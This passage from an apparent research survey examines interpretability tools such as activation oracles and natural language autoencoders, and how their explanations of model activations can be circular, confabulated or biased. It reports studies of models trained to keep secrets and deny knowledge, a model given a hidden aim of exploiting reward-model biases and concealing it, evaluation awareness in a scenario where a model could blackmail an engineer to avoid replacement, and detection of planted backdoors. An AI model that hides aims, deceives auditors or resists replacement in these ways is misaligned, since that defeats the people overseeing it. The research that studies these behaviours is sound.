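On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with all three kinds of training data. Always giving the same typical answer would score about 3–5%, because an answer was often correct for only three to five of the 100 people. Guessing from stereotypes should do no better, because the shuffling had separated the names from their stereotyped facts. The 14% is therefore evidence of privileged information, although the oracle was wrong in six out of seven cases. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy reached 35%, but the extra kinds of training data made no measurable difference. Karvonen and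 colleagues suggest that Haiku may have absorbed the facts differently.

They also point out that the target's own knowledge was fragile. The target answered more than 80% of open questions correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions about the same facts, where guessing gives 50%. Counting how many of the oracle's wrong answers were the stereotyped ones would allow a more direct comparison with LIT.

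Li and colleagues call information privileged only if prompting the target would not reveal it. PersonaQA doesn't meet this standard, because the target will usually state the facts if asked. Karvonen and colleagues' tests on models trained to keep secrets come closer to meeting it. One kind of model had learned to treat every user as a man, or every user as a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender about 97% of the time, from prompts that didn't mention it. When models followed a hidden instruction encoded in the prompt, the oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) checks directly whether prompting reveals a fact, by asking the target for it in 32 different phrasings before counting it as hidden.

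*Building Better Activation Oracles* reports a test in which an oracle had to explain why the model Qwen3-8B was about to go back and revise its reasoning. The original oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 when given the last 50 activations, more than Qwen3-8B itself scored when it answered the same question from the full text. With only the final activation, the oracle scored 1.26. The team also trained a model with the same objective on the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed similarly to an oracle. They ran this comparison early in the project and consider it too uncertain to be strong evidence, but it is the one most worth repeating.

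Their benchmark also gives the oracle identical tokens taken from different contexts and checks whether its answers differ. Differing answers show that the oracle uses more than the tokens themselves. It could still be reconstructing text, since the activations can contain traces of the earlier context.

Repeated sampling can filter out some confabulations. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Among the cases where at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but these were only about a fifth of all cases. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that agreement among 20 answers was also a useful measure of confidence for four oracles, but that the oracles' stated confidence was useless.

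However, agreement between samples can't detect a stereotype. A verbalizer that gives the stereotyped country 94% of the time would probably give the same wrong country in most of its samples, so the filter would keep that answer.

### Models that explain themselves

Most of these verbalizers were copies of the model they described. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that built PersonaQA, tested whether using a copy helps. They trained several models to label the features of Llama 3.1 8B from their directions alone, without example texts. All scores are out of 100, and the last two columns give the correlation between a feature's real activity and the activity a simulator predicts from its label.

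| Explainer | Match with reference label | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, whole activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |

The first column is weak evidence about the target. A language model wrote the reference labels, which came from Neuronpedia, and GPT-4.1 mini judged how well the new labels matched them. An explainer therefore scores well if it learns to label features the way another model does. If that model had labeled a feature for equal treatment "concern for others", the explainer would have lost points for giving the correct label.

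The researchers examined 100 labels that the judge had scored zero and attributed about 44% of the failures to poor reference labels and about 28% to real mistakes by the explainer. In one case, the reference label described technical terms about computation, but the feature fired on phrases such as "rather than". The explainer had correctly identified comparisons and contrasts.

Simulation is better because it is scored against the target's real activations. A language model still has to interpret each label, and the researchers trained that model on Neuronpedia labels too. But this is unlikely to explain why Llama scored more than twice as high as Qwen on whole activations.

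The advantage seems to come from having similar activations, not from being the same model. Llama 3 8B, a slightly older related model, did as well as the target itself. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on whole activations, and scored only 12.6 until the researchers trained a layer to translate the target's activations into its own.

Two other experiments use no model-written labels, because the researchers got the correct answers by running the target, this time Qwen3-8B. In one, they replaced some of its activations on "Paris is the capital of" with activations from "Rome is the capital of", and the explainer had to predict whether and how the output would change. Qwen was exactly right about itself 64% of the time, compared with 54% for Llama. In the other, the target answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict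 its answer without the hint. Qwen scored 83% and Llama 58%.

These are the strongest results in the paper, but the hint experiment doesn't require looking inside the target. The explainer receives only text, and a copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer because it would tend to give the same answer itself.

### Access and independence

An explainer that closely resembles the target model can best read its activations, but it probably also shares the most assumptions with it. Choosing a scorer from another company can make a label's test more independent, but choosing a verbalizer from another company can make the method fail. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its average accuracy on the currency and sport questions was about 0.08, compared with 0.64 when Llama read its own. Given activations from a phrase about paella, Ministral answered that the dish came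 from Japan. Li and colleagues note that better training might help.

If a Llama verbalizer and a Ministral verbalizer disagree about whether a Llama model is being fair, the disagreement may only mean that the Ministral verbalizer couldn't read the activations. If two Llama verbalizers agree, they may share a stereotype. Neither result is very informative without a separate test of how well each verbalizer reads known facts from the activations.

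A better compromise may be a verbalizer from the same family as the target but with different knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the two models respond differently. If the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. To apply this to values, researchers could pair a verbalizer that favours equal shares with a closely related target that favours reward for merit. If the verbalizer then described the target as favouring merit, that description would be hard to attribute to the verbalizer's own views.

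### The stereotype of a well-behaved assistant

Just as a verbalizer can associate the name Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan, it can associate the word "assistant" with being helpful, honest and polite. In an example from Li and colleagues, Llama had instructions to express itself through metaphors about art and design. When asked how the assistant would express itself, an untrained Ministral verbalizer answered that it would be clear, concise and friendly and would provide "helpful and accurate information". This answer describes a typical chatbot rather than Llama under those instructions, even though the verbalizer had received Llama's activations.

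The LIT verbalizer for Llama described the artistic style correctly, and in another example it described an assistant as creating a growing sense of paranoia, so trained verbalizers can give descriptions that don't fit the stereotype. But these were hand-picked examples of the kind of question LIT had trained on, and the assistant's behaviour followed written instructions. An auditor would usually worry more about values that training has put into the target's weights and no instruction mentions. The closest parallel is PersonaQA's shuffled facts, where LIT nearly always gave the stereotyped country of origin but gave the stereotyped answer less than half the time for the other attributes.

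A verbalizer can also seem accurate by repeating a stereotype. If a target model answers honestly in 95 of 100 conversations, a verbalizer that always describes it as honest is right 95% of the time but misses all five exceptions. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy separately for cases in which the target departs from what people expect of an assistant.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* found a bias of this kind in oracles built on Qwen, which often answered "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of what was asked. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing, so an auditor who asked whether the model was flattering the user would mostly have been told "No". The relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" still contained useful information, with an AUC of 0.83. Researchers should compare these probabilities across cases instead of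 relying on the oracle's stated answer.

The wording of a question can also push the explainer away from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues added that New Zealand's official currency "must be" the shekel, LIT agreed. A more tentative suggestion, that it might be the forint, did not mislead LIT in their example. Likewise, if an auditor asks what a model is hiding, the explainer could describe a hidden motive that the model doesn't have.

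Untrained models can also describe themselves too favourably. Before it was trained on the hint experiment, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases. The researchers had chosen the questions so that its answer changed in about half. We would expect this gap if Qwen was describing a model that reasons for itself and isn't swayed by hints.

Karvonen and colleagues' experiment with harmful advice comes closest to testing a disposition. They trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. They then gave an oracle the difference between each model's activations and the original model's on a harmless request for a joke. An auditing agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what the training had changed.

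The average score was about 2 out of 5, which means that the agent identified the subject, such as finance, but not that anything was wrong with the advice. Karvonen and colleagues argue that higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models behaved badly outside its subject. But the rubric gave a third point for noticing something wrong with the training itself, and the advice was harmful in all six. On this evidence, the oracle helped reveal the subject of the training, but not the disposition it produced.

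## Explanations trained to reconstruct the activation

An activation oracle is trained on questions with known answers, which rules out most questions about a model's values. The natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026, doesn't need known answers because it is trained to reconstruct the activation from a description.

### From activation to text and back

The method uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target model, stays fixed and supplies the activation of one token at one layer. In the main tests on Claude models, this layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description made up of four or five short passages. The third, the reconstructor, reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers that should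 match the original activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the verbalizer $V$ and the reconstructor $R$ together to reduce the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation, rescaled to length 1, and $z$ is a description of it written by the verbalizer. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that lead to small reconstruction errors. A penalty for moving too far from its earlier way of writing helps keep the text readable.

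The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$. If that error is 0.50 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This seems to avoid circularity, because the correct answer is the activation itself and no model grades the explanation. If a verbalizer described every activation as belonging to an honest, helpful assistant, the reconstructor couldn't tell the activations apart, and the FVE couldn't rise above 0. By contrast, an oracle could get high accuracy by relying on the same stereotype.

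The verbalizer also doesn't need to be asked a question, which could suggest an answer. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to search for and find training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language. With an oracle, they would have had to think of the right question in advance, which would have been hard.

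### Claude's guesses at the start

The loss does not require a description to be true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "loyalty" wherever it now writes "fairness", and the reverse, and the reconstructor learned to read the two words the other way round. Every rebuilt activation would be the same as before. More generally, for any reversible rewriting $g$ of the descriptions, a reconstructor that first undoes the rewriting has exactly the same error:

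$$\lVert h - R(g^{-1}(g(z)))\rVert^2 = \lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

So something other than the loss has to make the word "fairness" in an explanation refer to fairness. This depends partly on both models having already learned English, and partly on the initial training, which again uses a model's guesses.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer produced nonsense. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text and guess, without seeing any activations, what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of it. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. They write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and that this introduces unknown biases. They tried to limit these biases by using mostly ordinary text, where Claude had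 no assistant's character to speculate about. This first stage alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the style of Claude's summaries persists through the rest of training.

Suppose Claude reads a complaint about pay and writes that the passage is an argument about fairness. The verbalizer and reconstructor both learn to connect the word "fairness" with that kind of activation. The word can then help reconstruction even if the target model represents the passage only as a workplace dispute. This is the same problem as when an explainer and a scorer have learned the same mistake.

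*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* (2026) mentions an experiment in which a language model wrote descriptions from the text alone, without the activations. Reconstructions from these descriptions were about as good as those from a real verbalizer's descriptions. If this result generalizes, a high FVE isn't even evidence that the verbalizer used anything beyond what the text contains.

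Chalnev independently built a similar system for Qwen3-8B and described it in *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026). The system's initial training used questions about assistants and prediction of nearby words instead of summaries, and it mostly learned to guess the surrounding text. For a problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev suspects that later training will reinforce whatever the verbalizer does at the start, whether describing or guessing.

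### Rewording, false claims and themes

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, rewording a description should make the reconstruction much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Compressing a description to two or three sentences or removing its contradictions lowered the FVE more, but those changes also remove information. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

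The model that writes the descriptions and the model that reconstructs activations from them can still develop a private code. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small autoencoders on stories built from templates, so the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstruction came to depend on some false wording. A second reconstructor, trained without the pair's descriptions, mostly ignored that wording. These were toy systems, and the rewording tests are better evidence about the large systems.

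Read as ordinary English, however, the descriptions are often false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions for Opus 4.6 into claims about the input text and check each one. About 64% of claims about themes were right, compared with 28% of those that named a person, place or work and 24% of those about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

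This was surprising because true claims do help reconstruction. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, reconstruction error rose most when the deleted claim was true, less when it was false but on a related subject, and least when it was false and unrelated. The differences were noisy, so they are a poor guide to whether any one claim is true.

True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and Anthropic's researchers put more trust in claims that recur. But recurrence, like agreement between an oracle's samples, does little to reveal a systematic error, such as describing every pay dispute as a matter of fairness.

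In other autoencoders, false claims became more common during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on three open models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus, although any two quantities that rise during training will correlate strongly.

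They also examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. A DeepSeek model checked each claim against the text. In a separate test, it used only the description to pick the text's true continuation from ten options.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
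| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can evidently be very useful for recognising a text while most of its claims lack support. (Some unsupported claims may be correct statements about what the target expects next, which the text so far can't confirm.)

Lek and colleagues also found a mathematical blind spot in the reward. If $\mu$ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the smallest average error the reconstructor can achieve is

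$$2 - 2\lVert\mu\rVert$$

Suppose four kinds of text are equally common: approval of a pay deal, disapproval of it, forecasts of warm weather, and forecasts of cold weather. Suppose also that approval and disapproval have exactly opposite activations, as do the two forecasts. The description "a verdict on the pay deal" rules out the forecasts, but the two remaining activations still average to zero. The smallest possible error is therefore 2, the same as with no description, so the verbalizer gets no credit for an informative statement.

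Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For Gemma 3 12B, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 77.8% with their ordinary autoencoder to 60.8%, still a majority, and the descriptions were about as useful.

### Carthage and the false start

An independent robustness study, posted on the Alignment Forum in 2026, tested how much Claude's initial guesses matter. The researchers used Anthropic's released code on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only what Claude wrote.

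The simplest experiment added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every one of Claude's summaries. After the first stage of training, the verbalizer reliably added the sentence to its descriptions. The sentence disappeared in under 100 steps of reinforcement learning, about 12% of that stage. Descriptions had a limit of 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every activation wastes some of them.

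The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the summaries so that it would be hard to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of the descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. At the end, 2 of 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it.

If Claude had praised fairness in every summary, training would probably have removed the praise. But training can preserve a bias that varies with the text. If Claude describes demands for equal shares as "fairness" and demands for reward by merit as "resentment", the two words help the reconstructor distinguish two kinds of activation, so training would tend to keep them.

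In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to write only false statements related to the text. They compared the result with a normal autoencoder. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

| Initial summaries | FVE at start | FVE at end | Plausible claims at start | Plausible claims at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
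| Normal | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false statements almost caught up with the normal one on reconstruction, but 99.3% of its claims remained implausible. The normal autoencoder's claims became less plausible as its reconstruction improved. A reader could not tell from the final FVEs alone which autoencoder had started from false statements.

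One proposed explanation is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly, and an activation probably carries more information about its own token than about anything earlier. *Some observations about NLA explanations* had suggested something similar about the last paragraph of each description, which discusses the final token. Removing that paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. An autoencoder whose initial summaries contained only the last paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

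The other explanation is that false claims can still convey the theme. For a text about exercise machines, the system with the false start described a book on exercise for rehabilitation. There was no book, but the reconstructor could still use the description to link the activation to exercise. Both explanations could be true, and the second is a milder version of the swap between "fairness" and "loyalty".

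The study used a fairly old 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as in Anthropic's configuration. A Claude model judged the claims, and Claude had also written the summaries used to train the normal system, so the judge may have favoured that system. The exact percentages probably don't apply to larger models. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made far more plausible claims than the normal Qwen one, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61, which is a reason not to use FVE to compare two systems' honesty.

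### Changing one word

Statements about values often depend on a single word. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the reconstructor rebuilds the activation more accurately from the original description than from a copy with such a word changed. In one example, the original mentions trademark compliance, and the copy replaces "trademark" with "copyright".

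In all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, the original description gave the more accurate reconstruction. Against versions with one altered claim, it did so only 60.2% of the time, where chance is 50%. The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the true rate could be no better than chance. Altering a claim increased the error, measured as the angle between the rebuilt and real activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording the description without changing its meaning therefore increased the error more than making a claim false with nearly the same words.

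The 60.2% may be too low, because Denamganaï assumes that the original descriptions are true. Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims from a released autoencoder for the same model lacked support. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false claim is about as likely to improve the reconstruction as to worsen it, which pulls the result toward 50%.

Dingeto avoids this assumption by testing only whether a claim matters to the reconstruction, not whether it is true. Of 1,517 specific claims from the released Qwen autoencoder, only about 2% noticeably affected the reconstruction when reversed. The true share of claims that matter is probably higher, since the same kind of test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But the reconstruction survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto hid the content words, which suggests that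 the general subject accounts for most of the score.

None of these tests used moral claims. An obvious way to test such claims would be to replace "fair" with "unfair", or "wants to be fair" with "wants to look fair". The first change might well alter the reconstruction, because approval and disapproval appear in very different texts. The second would be much less likely to alter it, because the subject and most of the wording stay the same.

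### Evaluation awareness

Tests in which researchers changed the target's situation provide the best evidence that descriptions can reveal something the target doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined without mentioning any suspicion, but a description of its activations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

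For each transcript, the researchers described 50 random tokens from the model's responses. A grader model counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On 186 descriptions that two of the researchers graded by hand, the grader agreed with them 97% of the time. The team then made three comparisons that should change how strongly the model suspects a test:

- They compared 16 evaluations with real use. The measure flagged 4% of transcripts from Claude Code, a programming tool, and more than 5% on 10 of the evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test.
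- They steered the model toward or away from a direction for being tested. The measure rose and fell as predicted on all six evaluations.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several of the changes were within the noise.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the measure flagged 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

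These results are much more informative than an FVE, because a verbalizer that ignored the activations could not have produced them unless it was reconstructing the prompt. The percentages mean little, though, because one flagged token in the 50 sampled is enough. If errors were independent, about one mistaken flag in 1,200 tokens would produce a 4% false-alarm rate. Sampling more tokens would raise every figure. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned a test, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long response.

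It is also unclear what the measure tracks. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes, since the rewriting deliberately made prompts less artificial. The false alarms also fit this objection, because both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure apparently responded to testing as a topic, but the researchers wanted it to detect the model's belief that it was being tested. A useful control would be real requests that look like tests, such as exam questions that students paste into a chat.

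### A sentence about fairness

Suppose an autoencoder describes an activation from a model that is writing a loan decision: "Loan decision for a first-time applicant; the model wants to treat the applicant fairly." The activation rebuilt from this description is very close to the original. Šekrst and Geld distinguish words that identify a state from words that describe what it does. The mention of the loan and the applicant may be enough to identify the activation, in which case the description scores well even though the clause about fairness adds nothing to the reconstruction.

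An auditor can check this by deleting the clause. If the reconstruction error rises, the clause carried some information about the activation, and if nearby descriptions also mention fairness, this is reasonable evidence of a value concept. That evidence could still reflect the bias in Claude's initial summaries. It also gives almost no indication of whether the model wants to be fair, because the phrase "wants to look fair" might reconstruct the activation equally well.

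A description that doesn't mention fairness is also weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. Chalnev gave a model simple multiplication problems with two-digit answers. A linear probe recovered the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the descriptions contained it only 52% of the time. Descriptions have limited length, so they leave things out, and the reward doesn't specifically favour including what an auditor cares about.

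The reconstructor also can't yet check ordinary feature labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) turned the labels of SAE features into activations and compared them with the features' actual directions. The match was almost always very poor, perhaps because an SAE direction is unlike a complete activation.

Editing the description is a better test of the clause about fairness, because it checks the clause against the target's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a hidden instruction that rewarded even numbers. When a user asked for an odd number, the model nearly always chose an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random direction did. The original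 behaviour was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service, so this is a demonstration more than a general result.

The same method would expose a pair of models that had swapped "fairness" and "loyalty", because editing one word would change decisions about the other value. In the loan example, an auditor could change "wants to treat the applicant fairly" to "wants to look fair" and compare the model's decisions when it does and doesn't expect a review. If the decisions became less fair only when the model didn't expect a review, the activation would have some connection to how the model treats people. It could still represent an instruction to be fair instead of a settled disposition. Šekrst and Geld point out that the same is possible for the rewarded numbers.

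## Designing a study that breaks the circularity

A study can avoid circularity if its result depends on something the explainer's views can't change. That could be a value researchers trained into the target, an amount of money the target paid out, or the judgement of a person who disagrees with the explainer. No single test covers all five points where the explainer's concepts can enter (the texts, the contrast examples, the label, the score and the summary), so a good study needs several tests. For example, a team might want to know whether its explainer can identify a model's view of how a bonus should be divided.

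### Planting a value the explainer would not guess

The team starts with a small open model and three standards for dividing a bonus: equal shares, sales and years of service. It trains 12 copies of the model, two for each of the six possible rankings of these standards. Each training example offers two ways to split a bonus, based on different standards, and the copy learns to choose the one whose standard comes higher in its assigned ranking. The team then has the explainer describe each copy, or target, without telling it the target's ranking.

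With this balanced set, the explainer can't do well by giving its own opinion. If it always names the same order, it will be right about exactly 2 of the 12 targets. If it guesses at random, it has less than a 1% chance of being right about 6 or more. PersonaQA's shuffled facts provided the same control for countries and sports.

The team should calculate the splits arithmetically. If a language model writes stories about rewarding loyalty instead, the team will plant that model's concept of loyalty, and an explainer with the same concept will have an advantage. The examples should also leave out words such as "fair" and "deserve". After training, the team has to check that each copy follows its order in new decisions, such as who gets the first choice of holiday dates, because the training may have planted a habit about bonuses rather than a value.

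The team can also ask the explainer how it would divide a bonus itself, without giving it any activations to read. If most of its wrong descriptions match that answer, it is probably describing its own view.

If researchers plant a value by training it into a model, they can check the contrast examples and labels against a known answer without relying on a model's judgement. Most research groups can afford twelve small training runs. However, a value from recent, narrow training may be easier to find than one that a model learned gradually from many kinds of text. An explainer's failure on planted values is therefore stronger evidence against it than success is evidence for it.

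### Audits of models with planted aims

In most existing studies, researchers plant a hidden aim in a model and then test whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose aim was to please reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its training text included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases that all reward models supposedly have. Some of the biases were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to recommending a doctor's visit. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

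In an earlier audit of such a model, three of four human teams uncovered the aim, using methods that included SAEs and searches of the training data. The newer study used an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. The agent could question the model and, in some conditions, use an SAE, a natural language autoencoder or a search of the training data. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the natural language autoencoder found the aim 12–15% of the time and agents without it found the aim less than 3% of the time.

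The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help agents. It revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. It did not help agents find many more biases, and its main benefit was linking a bias they had already noticed to its cause. When agents could search only the pretraining text, they often found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder made no difference.

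Claude models wrote the autoencoder's initial summaries, carried out the audits and graded the reports. Using Claude for all three would be a serious problem if the answer were unknown, but the researchers had planted it themselves. They also chose Sonnet 4.6 because it hadn't learned about the earlier paper on this game. Finding such a model will become harder as descriptions of planted aims enter later models' training data.

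The success rate is weaker evidence that the autoencoder reads activations. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study, and it might have recalled the study rather than read about it in the activations. A good control would feed activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 to the same verbalizer. If it still mentioned reward-model biases, those mentions would have come from the verbalizer. This would matter to a team testing whether explanations follow the target's activations, though it might not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned.

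The bonus study could avoid this problem by training one autoencoder on the original model and using it for all 12 copies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that autoencoders seem to transfer well between versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. Training only one autoencoder would also save money, since the reinforcement learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs (576 GPU-hours) for Gemma 3 27B.

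The researchers also trained the autoencoder on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The output of an autoencoder for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose, so 12–15% may be optimistic.

To win, an agent had to show that the model had learned its biases were a documented fact about reward models. That is closer to finding a concept than to finding a disposition, although the agents could also observe the biased behaviour. The team added a grading rule that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, then adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with two researchers on 22 reports. The rule is reasonable, but it favours agents with tools that read internals. Testing the grader on a fresh set of hand-graded reports would have been a better check.

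These success rates also don't measure false alarms. A study should include copies with no planted aim and count how often the auditor reports one anyway.

Auditors can also look for planted behaviour without a verbalizer. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning. The comparison helped an auditor find backdoors and other hidden behaviours planted in the models. This works only if the auditor has the earlier version of the model.

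### Crossing explainers, scorers and people

Nobody knows the correct labels for an ordinary model's features, but a team can measure how much a label's score depends on which model or person wrote and tested it. In an invented example, labels for value features score 0.86 on average when the same model writes and scores them, 0.78 when a different model scores them, and 0.74 when people score them.

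The extra 0.08 in the first score could come from circularity, or model B could be a worse scorer. To separate these explanations, the team needs both models to write labels and both to score all of them. The table shows two possible results that would look identical if the team tested only model A's labels.

| Possible result | Labels written by | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is a worse scorer | A | 0.86 | 0.78 |
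| B is a worse scorer | B | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Each model does better with its own labels | A | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Each model does better with its own labels | B | 0.78 | 0.86 |

If $S_{AB}$ is the average score that B gives to A's labels, the advantage of using the same model twice is

$$\frac{S_{AA}+S_{BB}}{2}-\frac{S_{AB}+S_{BA}}{2}$$

This is 0 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

A real advantage of 0.08 measures how much the score depends on meanings that another reader may not share. It doesn't show that the labels are wrong. The target's activations determine the correct answers in a detection test, so a shared idea raises the score only where it helps predict the feature. If A uses "fairness" to mean equal shares, another copy of A will understand the label and predict the feature well, but B may not. An auditor should use the lower score unless the label states the meaning explicitly.

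Finding no advantage wouldn't prove independence either. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and Chetvergov and colleagues found that their mistakes about values were almost as similar between model families as within them. The crossed design wouldn't reveal a mistake that A and B share.

Human scorers are a better check on errors that models share. In the example, the score falls by another 0.04 when people do the scoring, but some of that drop may occur because people get tired, skim long labels and misread instructions. The drop may also be due to chance. If the difference between the model's and people's scores varies across features with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval for the drop runs from about 0.01 to 0.07 with 100 features, but includes zero with 27.

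Guessing gives 0.50, so the labels scored 0.36 above chance when the same model used them and 0.24 above chance when people did. About two-thirds of the margin above chance therefore remains when people use the labels.

Parkhamchuk and Payne carried out part of such a design for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote one set of labels using Delphi, EleutherAI's standard software, and a second set as an agent that could run experiments. Interpretability researchers wrote a third set by hand, using prompt tests and steering. Haiku then scored all three sets.

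| Who wrote the labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Haiku as an agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Haiku with Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The expert labels that scored lower were not necessarily worse. One expert described a feature as activating on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". This label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5%. Another expert recognised that a feature predicts upcoming words about applications. That label scored 55%, while a label describing the feature's inputs scored 85.5%.

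Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the SAE features limits the scores. But that doesn't explain why Haiku could use its own labels so much better than the experts'. The experts were trying to cover weak activations and effects on output, which don't raise the detection score. Haiku may also find its own style of label easier to apply. People would have to score all three sets of labels to separate these two explanations, but the agent's behaviour supports the first. As the researchers revised its instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's because those scored well, and it rarely used steering because steering didn't raise the score.

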